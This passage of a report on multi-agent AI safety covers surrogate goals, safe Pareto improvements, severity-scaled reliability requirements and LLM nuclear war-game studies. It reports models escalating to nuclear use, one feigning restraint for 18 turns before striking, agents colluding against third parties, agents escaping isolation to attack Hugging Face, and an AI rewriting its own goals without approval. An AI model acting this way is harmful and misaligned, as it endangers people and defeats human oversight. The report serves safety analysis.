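The researchers asked for 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match and the three-step method was a close second, while the single prompt did much worse. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are weak, because the model often refused to rewrite threats and the method produced usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios.

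A surrogate goal can also have side effects. An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might, for example, waste its principal's time campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers therefore created another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, and measured how much each method changed the models' behaviour.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
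|---|---|
| Three steps | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, reasoning before the answer | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Single prompt, immediate answer | more than 10% |

The single prompt also badly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. The three-step method seems the best of the four methods because it matched ordinary responses nearly as well as fine-tuning did and disturbed other behaviour less.

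The researchers used November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Claude 3 Opus, and did their fine-tuning in April 2024. These models were already old when the paper came out. Current models would probably follow the single prompt more accurately, but they might also be quicker to recognize that burning money doesn't hurt their user, and so refuse to pay. The three-step method guards against this because the model that makes the final decision is never shown the surrogate threat.

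The models also needed a lot of guidance about threats in general. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to serious ones, so the researchers added instructions on which threats to take seriously. Since every threat came from a prepared scenario, the experiment tested only how the target responds to threats, not whether an agent pursuing a goal would choose to threaten the surrogate.

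### Threats that miss the surrogate

A threatener will choose the surrogate only if it believes the agent cares about the surrogate. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does, but a good surrogate goal has no effect on what the agent does unless somebody makes a threat. The florist's agent could make its goal more convincing by spending money to stop other people burning banknotes, but that would waste the florist's money. Letting outsiders inspect an agent's goals may be a better option for AI developers, though Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that this takes a high degree of transparency.

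If the bakery's agent doesn't believe in the surrogate, or has never heard of it, it will still threaten to block the bay. The florist's agent still cares about the bay and responds as before, so the florist is no worse off than without the surrogate. This argument is fairly good, but it fails if the florist also makes its agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this change because it gives threateners a positive reason to switch to threatening the surrogate. A bakery that ignored the surrogate would then meet more refusals and block the bay more often.

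The threatener may also know something that makes the real threat more attractive. Suppose the bakery has learned that its fine would be only £40. Blocking the bay is then cheaper than burning £60, so its agent goes back to threatening the bay. The florist could lower the surrogate to £40 to redirect this bakery's threats again, but a bakery that faces the full £60 fine could then carry out threats more cheaply than before. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) mathematically models how such private information affects surrogate goals.

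Threats will probably become more frequent if the surrogate makes them cheaper or safer for the threatener. A death threat is a crime, whereas a threat to make a platinum sphere may not be. With the surrogate, each threat costs the florist £200 instead of £260, so the florist loses more overall if threats become more than 30% more frequent. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate that makes threats neither more nor less attractive, but admits that this is hard, because the expense and risk of carrying out each kind of threat can change over time and differ between threateners.

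Whether a surrogate goal is worth having depends heavily on how severe the threatened harm is. If a blocked bay would cost the florist £30,000 instead of £300, each ordinary threat would cost it 0.8 × £250 + 0.2 × £30,000 = £6,200 on average. The surrogate goal would be worth having even if threats became 30 times as frequent. For minor threats, a surrogate goal may easily do more harm than good.

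In the most difficult version of this objection, the florist knows that its agent will have a surrogate goal, so before any threat arises it may give the agent tougher bargaining instructions than it would otherwise have dared to. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two standards that other parties might require. Under the weaker one, an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side takes part. Under the stronger one, its demands must be what they would have been if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected a real fight, meets the first standard and fails the second. One remedy is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining, so that the agent that sets the demands already cares about the threats they may provoke. It's hard to see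 how an outsider could check that a company had done this first.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents have an advantage over countries and shopkeepers because they may be able to read each other's code before they act. When each program can read the others, game theorists call a set of programs a program equilibrium if no principal gains by submitting a different program. Suppose that Ruth and Owen both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so Ruth and Owen each get 2. If Owen instead submits a program that defects, the programs are no longer identical, so Ruth's also defects and Owen gets 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium at a single dinner, without a contract or a mediator.

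Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to agree on a deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two assistants arranging a meeting. Their principals prefer different slots, and each expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand. Both submit programs that insist on their own slot, so the meeting never happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can even encourage such demands, because an agent whose code is visible can prove that it won't back down.

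DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful, each program names an outcome that is better for both. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original plans. In the meeting example, both assistants could name a third slot that is neither principal's first choice but that both prefer to no meeting.

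Adding the renegotiation step benefits both sides if they name the same outcome, and changes nothing if the other program names a different one or can't renegotiate. The researchers prove that each side always does at least as well, by its own estimate, with the step as without it, assuming that other programs won't treat an agent more harshly because it is willing to renegotiate.

### Choosing among improvements

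Almost any peaceful outcome is better than a fight, so the agents may now disagree about which improvement to choose. Northland might propose a lottery that it wins 60% of the time, and Southland might insist on equal odds. Either lottery is better for both countries than a fight, but the countries will still fight if neither agent gives way. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this problem in their original paper. A failure at this stage leaves the countries no worse off than they would have been without the attempt.

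DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program names a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule known in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about what each side expects, every agent can safely include outcomes that give the other side no more than it would have got by giving in. If both do this, each is guaranteed at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

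In the territory dispute, the agents could insist on 6 or settle for 4, so the worst efficient outcome for each country is 4. A breakdown would then be worth at least 4 instead of 1, and each country's expected payoff would rise from 4.2 to at least 4.8. But if an agent could demand the whole territory, the worst efficient outcome would be 0, which is less than the 1 a country gets from fighting, so the guarantee would be worthless. If fighting reduced each country's payoff by 20 instead of 4, a fight would be worth 5 − 20 = −15, and a guarantee of 0 would leave each country at least 15 better off than fighting. The result therefore helps most when fighting is worse than surrendering.

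A flaw in the guarantee is that it can leave an agent with nothing to lose by insisting. If failed talks give each country 4, insisting earns 6 or 4, while settling earns 5 or 4. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published procedure can be exploited this way. It expects that an agent could fix the problem by offering the fallback only to counterparts that haven't become more aggressive, but hasn't yet confirmed this formally. The agent would then have to verify what the other would have demanded in different circumstances, which is harder than reading what it demands now. The theory also assumes that agents commit at the same moment and can read each other's programs exactly, but an agent built on a large language model is very far from a short program that a rival can check line by line.

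Developers could accidentally rule out these designs. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, so the Center suggests an exception for such cases. That exception seems risky because it would let an AI rewrite its own goals when nobody can check them. A developer that wants its agent to have a surrogate goal can instead add and test it before release.

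A safe Pareto improvement guarantees only that the principals end up no worse off, so it can still harm third parties. When two petrol stations fail to agree on high prices, the price war that follows hurts the stations but benefits motorists. If the stations' agents settled such disputes by lottery and kept prices high, both stations would be better off, but motorists would pay more for petrol.

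## Why graver consequences may call for stricter requirements

Several mechanisms that keep agents cooperating are weakest when the harm is greatest. A victim that has lost everything can't retaliate, and a deposit can't cover damage many times its size. These are reasons to set stricter requirements for a laboratory agent than for one that makes dinner reservations. More general arguments also favor tightening requirements as severity rises, but they don't all support the same kind of requirement.

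### A budget for losses

Suppose a regulator will tolerate average losses of B a year from some type of agent. The agents have N interactions a year, a share p of these fail, and each failure costs S. The expected yearly loss is N × p × S, which stays within the budget if

p ≤ B/(N × S)

The table uses a budget of $1 million and 10 million interactions a year.

| Loss per failure (S) | Highest tolerable failure rate (p) | Average time between failures at that rate |
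|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | every interaction may fail | 3 seconds |
| $1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 hours |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 year |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1,000 years |

The first row roughly explains why a town might leave restaurant bookings unregulated. The requirement in the last row is so strict that a regulator would probably never see a failure if the agents met it.

The formula assumes that the regulator tolerates the same yearly loss whatever the agents do. A regulator might instead prefer to minimise the combined cost of failures and safety measures. If every tenfold cut in the failure rate costs the same amount, reaching a rate of p costs k × ln(1/p) for some constant k. The total cost is then lowest at p = k/(N × S), which is the budget rule with k in place of B. But if each tenfold cut costs ten times as much as the one before, reaching p costs k/p, and the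 best rate is √(k/(N × S)). A harm a million times as large then justifies a failure rate only a thousand times as low. Requirements should tighten with severity in both cases, but how steeply depends on how fast the cost of safety rises as the failure rate falls.

Averages can also understate the harm from a single large loss. A firm that loses $1 million a year for a thousand years loses as much in total as one that loses $1 billion tomorrow, but probably only the second goes bankrupt. S should include consequences such as bankruptcy, which makes the case for strictness stronger than it appears in the table.

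### How much testing a low failure rate takes

A developer also has to show that its agent meets the target. If the true failure rate is p, n independent trials will all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the developer needs about 3/p trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7/p trials in total.

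For a target of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 trials, which is practical in a simulator. For 1 in 10 billion, it means 30 billion trials, and the agents in the table would take 3,000 years to have that many interactions.

Engineers had trouble verifying strict safety requirements long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Testing to that standard would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of such software. They also found that extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults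 would still require an excessive number of tests.

Having several agents check one another adds less safety if they tend to miss the same errors. If two agents each miss a dangerous error once in 10,000 times, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only once in 100 million times. But if the second agent misses 1% of the errors that the first misses, both miss it once in a million times, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli doubted the assumption of independence even for programs that separate teams had written. It is much harder to defend for copies of one model, which have the same training and often, as in Anthropic's experiments, the same ideas.

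The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A rival agent looking for a weakness may find the one message in ten billion that causes a failure and send it repeatedly.

Testing can still be useful if the developer changes the other numbers in the formula. Suppose that 300,000 trials without a failure have shown that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. With a budget of $1 million, the developer could allow the agent only 100 interactions a year with $1 billion at stake in each. Or it could keep all 10 million interactions and limit the loss from any single failure to $10,000, for example by capping what the agent can spend.

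Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend something similar based on their experience with aircraft and other critical systems. When engineers can't be confident in one component, they add another that compensates for it, such as a "guard", which checks the system's behaviour as it runs and is simple enough to verify thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby found nothing of this kind in the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined, which relied on looking for faults in a model and then adjusting that same model. So for the gravest harms, a stricter requirement has to limit what the agent can do, not just raise the score it must reach on the same test.

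### Failures that nobody can repair

Two agents can have the same expected loss and still call for different requirements. Suppose a fault in a purchasing agent would cause 100 failures a year, each costing $1 million. If the developer notices the first failure and corrects the fault, the total loss is $1 million instead of $100 million. If a fault in a second agent would cause a single $100 million failure, correcting it after that failure would prevent none of the loss. People can manage the first agent partly by trial and error, but they have to get the second right before it fails.

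*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies this reasoning to institutions. Regulators of nuclear power and organisers of pandemic response learned to coordinate over decades of practice. With AI, the potential harm is growing while the time to respond is shrinking, so learning from failures may become undesirable or impossible. Mengesha argues that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, so AI developers, infrastructure operators and public agencies should file their planned responses to specific disasters in a shared registry in advance.

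Irreversible risks also accumulate. With its safety check, the laboratory in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance of an accident each year. Over a century, that adds up to a 9.5% chance of at least one accident. A hundred such laboratories would have about the same chance every year. A regulator that approves each laboratory separately could easily miss the combined risk.

Lukas Gloor's *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016) argues for paying special attention to the worst outcomes. Gloor recommends "fail-safe" measures, such as surrogate goals, to keep an AI system that has already failed from causing those outcomes, because avoiding them may be much easier than making everything go right.

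Preventing even a few of the worst failures can save more than preventing all the ordinary ones. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 of an agent's failures cost £100 each and the other costs £1 million. The average cost per failure is then £99 + £10,000 = £10,099. Preventing every ordinary failure would reduce this average by £99, while preventing just one in ten of the worst failures would reduce it by £1,000. A developer that counted failures without considering their size would focus on the ordinary ones and save less.

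This argument should apply only when there is a plausible path from the failure to the harm. Otherwise, anyone could rule out an agent that books restaurant tables by imagining a way for a booking to end civilisation, because the budget formula requires a failure rate of zero when S is infinite. An agent that controls laboratory equipment has a plausible path to grave harm, and a booking agent that can access only restaurant websites almost certainly doesn't. In cases between these extremes, people will disagree about probabilities that no test can settle.

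### Whether agents grow cautious by themselves

Strict requirements would matter less if agents became more careful on their own as the stakes rose. Simulated nuclear crises are an extreme test of this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities.

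In 95% of games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne sets for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. This figure may overstate how often the models fired them, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents escalated.

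Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including a purely symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose one. When the models calmed a crisis, they did it by attacking less. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2 the most. In open-ended games, the median of the highest step it took in each game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, the median was a step more severe than threatening to destroy cities, and it won six of eight. In one of these games, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns and then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing that record.

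But the deadline games also had more desperate plots. In one, both leaders were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the difference in plots makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the deadline.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a simpler experiment that changed one condition at a time. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Four models played each version 20 times.

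| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| The same, but the agents know there are ten periods | 100% |
| The same as the first, but with three agents | 81.3% |
| The same as the first, but with public messages | 42.5% |

A known ending therefore seems to make conflict more likely, as the theory of repeated games predicts. The high rate in the first version is less surprising given that an attack ends the game, so the victim can never retaliate. Most of the attackers struck in the first period.

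The messages in Chupilkin's game were not binding, yet they reduced conflict. Payne reports a more worrying result, that conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other's signals credible. But the evidence for this is very thin, because it comes from three games in which a model played against a copy of itself, and the results conflict. The two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, went nuclear by turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility and went nuclear on the first turn, sooner than either other pair.

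### What role-play can show

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and the side with enough territory won. Several scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. A model that simply tried to win would therefore have had little reason to make concessions, which makes their absence much less surprising. The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior, though, since the two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same game without firing anything.

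Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. This is a good objection to using models in place of human players, but the question here is how models behave. More relevant is their view that the escalation comes from what models are trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. The training data seldom includes the private discussions in which officials express doubts.

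More seriously, the same model can look peaceful in one game and ruthless in another. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a board game. The opponent couldn't retaliate, and the instructions said that the leaders expected to win but didn't mention civilians. Even when its side was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 advised a nuclear launch in all 30 English runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

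*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models on 76 expert-written crisis scenarios, without instructing them to win. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, although they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Across the studies, GPT-5.2 was passive in Payne's open-ended games and aggressive in the ones with deadlines, and it launched readily in Touchent's board game but almost never in the expert scenarios. Its behavior varied too much between these settings to call it either a cautious or a reckless model.

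The benchmark also directly tests whether higher stakes make models more careful. The researchers added sentences stating that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none chose them significantly less often. The mention of a strike may partly explain the increase, but the result doesn't support the hope that models become more cautious on their own.

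Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's advice. In runs where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet advised a launch 93% of the time when Touchent's English prompt told it to reason in English, and 37% of the time when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't know whether the model would give the same answer again.

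Elbaum and Panter (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from this sensitivity in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They repeated part of an earlier war game from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five models tested in the earlier study escalated unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral 7B. When they asked it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it launched no nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such uses of language models are premature.

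The instruction is easy to add and clearly worth including. But Elbaum and Panter ran each version only ten times. If none of ten games includes a nuclear attack, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 26%. A lower average score is also little comfort if the rare worst case matters most. We can't estimate from these experiments how often an agent would escalate in a real crisis. But they show that its restraint can disappear when the wording, the deadline or the goal changes, so a safeguard against catastrophe shouldn't depend on that restraint.

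### Arguments against scaling by severity

Requirements can match the severity of a failure only if somebody can judge that severity in advance. Aviation's record suggests this is hard. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, failures involving software in modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that didn't cover every hazard, and no crash has happened because engineers failed to check that the software met those requirements. Before the fatal 737 MAX crashes, for instance, Boeing hadn't properly dealt with what a single faulty sensor could do. The problem is harder for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it.

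One way to judge how much harm an agent could do is to look at what it can reach, which is easier than predicting particular accidents. An agent with access to a loading-bay timetable can do less damage than one that also controls the shop's bank account. But an agent may reach more than its designers intended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were supposed to be isolated. An assessment should therefore also consider what an agent could reach if one barrier failed.

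Focusing on disasters could also leave smaller harms unregulated. Suppose that agents make 10 billion purchases a year and overpay by $1 on a tenth of them. Each loss is small, but together customers lose $1 billion a year. The budget formula covers losses like these because it multiplies the loss per failure by the number of interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby are concerned about unemployment, worse work and declining trust in institutions, which merely mediocre AI could cause without any malicious user. The formula doesn't work when harm is hard to price or to trace to particular failures. For example, nobody can tell which automated message made people stop trusting their bank. A sensible regulator would consider the total harm as well as the worst single failure, and would need other tools for harms like lost trust.

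Strict rules can also do harm. If human staff cause a laboratory accident in 1% of years and an agent would do so in 0.5%, a rule that allows at most 0.1% keeps the staff in place, at twice the risk the agent would pose. To be fair, the agent should be compared with whatever it would replace. But the agent may also make laboratory work much cheaper. If the laboratory then runs ten times as many experiments, and the risk rises in proportion, the chance of an accident goes from 1% a year with the staff to about 5% with the agent. The regulator has to weigh the added risk against the value of the extra research.

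Users may also move to systems with laxer rules, and Mengesha notes that regulators are wary of driving innovation abroad. Suppose a rule cuts failures to a tenth of their former rate, but a share d of users switch to a foreign system that fails three times as often as the original did. Total failures still fall if

0.1(1 − d) + 3d < 1

which means d below about 31%. The rule can therefore survive a fair amount of evasion. If the harm stays with the people who switch, a country might accept even more. But a pathogen from a foreign laboratory can cross borders, so for the gravest harms a national rule needs support from other countries. Competition between developers can have a similar effect. Mengesha points out that under Anthropic's policy proposals, a developer may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same level of capability without them.

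Perhaps the hardest objection is that others will exploit restrained agents. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against other models in Payne's tournament, partly because its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. A country or company that knew this would hesitate to let such an agent negotiate for it.

Whether an agent should rule out threats of war depends on how much it loses by doing so and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that Northland's agent never threatens war and so loses 1 more point per territorial dispute, and that a catastrophic war would lose Northland 1,000 points. Restraint is then worthwhile if it prevents such a war in more than one in 1,000 disputes. Payne's tournament couldn't measure this trade-off because it scored territory, not deaths. An agent that rules out irreversible actions can still defend its interests by refusing a deal, stopping trade or retaliating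 in ways that can later be undone.

That reply is weaker if being exploited is itself a catastrophe, as it would be for a country facing conquest. Its government will want to loosen the limits on its agent as soon as it suspects that the other side has none. Restraint that gives way under pressure may be the most dangerous kind, because the other side relies on it until it fails, as Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's restraint. A limit that binds both sides, and that neither agent can remove, would avoid this. A trading platform can impose such a limit on the companies that use it, but two rival states would have to agree on one and find a way to check each other's compliance.

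## Turning severity into design requirements

Engineers who design aircraft, cars and chemical plants have matched safety requirements to potential harm for decades. They usually work in five steps: identify what can go wrong, grade the harm, set a target, choose design measures, and require more evidence for higher grades. AI developers and regulators can borrow most of this procedure, but they have to extend it to cover interactions between agents.

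Suppose two hospitals share an emergency store of blood, and each has an AI agent that orders from it. These agents face the same dilemma as Ruth's and Owen's agents, but a patient may die if both order as much blood as they can.

### Finding what can go wrong between agents

The three ways groups of agents fail provide a first list of hazards. The two agents miscoordinate if each assumes the other has reordered a rare blood type. They conflict if both hoard blood during a shortage. They collude if they divide the stored blood between them and leave none for a small clinic that also depends on it.

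Designers can search more systematically by taking every action a system can perform and considering what would happen if it came too early, too late, in the wrong situation or not at all. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies this method to driver-assistance systems on city buses. For one type of cruise control, it lists 11 actions, 70 ways those actions could be unsafe, and 83 scenarios that could lead to unsafe actions.

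One hazard on their list was a bus that moves while its passenger door is open. An engineer who tested the cruise control and the door separately could easily miss this, because the danger comes from one system lacking information about what the other is doing. Agents can have the same problem with words. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), warns that agents from different organisations may use the same term with different meanings. One hospital's agent might mark blood as "reserved" because a patient needs it tonight, while the other hospital's agent takes "reserved" to mean it is still available.

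### Grading the harm

Car manufacturers grade hazards using ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). They rate each hazard on severity, exposure (how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how easily the driver or somebody else can avert the harm).

| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
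| **1** | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| **2** | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| **3** | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| **4** | – | High probability | – |

Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The levels in the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* match the sum of the ratings. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. If the total is lower, or any rating is 0, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

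The same fault can get different levels in different situations. Becker and colleagues gave unwanted acceleration level C in a cruise control system, because the bus could hit a pedestrian at over 30 mph. In an automatic parking system, which works at low speed, the same fault got level A.

In the hospital example, a patient who can't get blood may die, so severity is 3. Suppose shortages are rare enough for an exposure of 2. If a nurse sees every order and can easily phone the other hospital in time, controllability is 1 and the total is 6, which is too low for an integrity level. If the agents order overnight and nobody looks until morning, controllability is 3 and the total is 8, or level B.

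Agents will often score poorly on controllability, because they can finish a deal before anyone reads the first message. Becker and colleagues could give buses better ratings partly because a trained driver was at the wheel, and they warn that this may not hold for self-driving buses.

The severity scale stops too low for agents, since its top rating of 3 covers one death and would equally cover a million. This hardly matters for cars, but a scheme for agents needs higher classes and a separate rating for whether the damage can be undone. Adding up the ratings also lets rarity offset severity, so a fatal hazard with an exposure of 1 never gets more than level A. That would be a poor way to grade the risk of war, though it may be reasonable for a car on an unusual road.

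### Setting a target

Aircraft manufacturers work with explicit probabilities. The table shows the classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

| Class of failure | Effect on people on board | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety effect** | Inconvenience | No limit |
| **Minor** | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
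| **Major** | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| **Hazardous** | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure for catastrophic failures comes from rough estimates. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion hours.

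The hospitals could set a target in the same way. If they tolerate one death in 100 years from their agents' orders, and their analysts find 20 ways for such a death to happen, each way gets a limit of one death in 2,000 years. The weak point is the count of 20 because, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do. Many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agent to a short list of actions, which makes the analysis possible but the agent less useful.

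Engineers also have to decide how reliable each safeguard must be. Many use IEC 61508. *Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020) describes it as a basic standard for all kinds of industry, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels. According to HSE, Britain's safety regulator, how engineers measure a safeguard's reliability depends on how often it has to act. They use the probability that it fails when needed if it acts at most once a year, and the number of failures per hour if it acts more often or all the time.

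| Safety integrity level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| **2** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| **3** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| **4** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

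Suppose the blood store has a simple program that refuses any order that would use up the other hospital's emergency reserve. Without it, the agents would empty the store during a shortage about once every ten years. Reducing this to once every 2,000 years requires a program that fails at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which puts it in level 2.

The hospitals couldn't avoid this requirement by claiming that their agents almost never misbehave. Under IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they also build that system to the standard.

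### Measures and evidence

The reserve program makes it practical to gather the evidence. By the calculation in the previous section, 600 realistic test orders without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 200 times. Showing directly that the agents empty the store less than once in 2,000 years would take about 6,000 years.

The FAA also requires that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. A hospital might try to meet this rule by having a second agent check the first one's orders, but both could make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A short program that compares an order with the remaining stock is less likely to share the agents' mistakes.

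When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence about how carefully the manufacturer developed it, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. If experience shows that a supposedly near-impossible failure can happen, the aircraft doesn't comply, even if the failure's calculated probability is low enough.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes four levels of evidence for AI. The weakest systems need none. Stronger ones need a safety audit, then a calculated upper limit on the risk of major harm, and finally a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including a kill switch that nobody can remove. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, expects AI to help by writing verifiable programs to replace unverifiable neural networks. A proof for the reserve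 program would be fairly easy because the program is short. It would show that the program protects the reserve, but not that the reserve is large enough.

Evidence about how agents interact has to come from testing them together. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as confidence grows. The testers should also deliberately cause faults, for instance by corrupting a message, delaying a reply or taking an agent offline. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the human reviewers by giving them records of completed jobs and asking what happened and when they could have intervened. If the hospital's reviewers can't work out from the records why the blood ran out, the hospital shouldn't count on them to prevent another shortage.

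### What AI risk schemes grade

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a report on a meeting of experts published by an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards that the developer specifies in advance. In its example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance might not, while for serious harm, a 1% chance might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. The developer could choose any safeguards that reduce the risk enough, or a regulator could impose a fixed list.

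They recommend wider safety margins in the higher tiers. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of serious harm, and a system's estimated risk is 4%, but the estimate could be off by two percentage points. The system belongs in the tier above the limit, because the true risk could be 6%. They also recommend grading a system before training begins, at several later stages, and after release if its abilities or the threats around it change.

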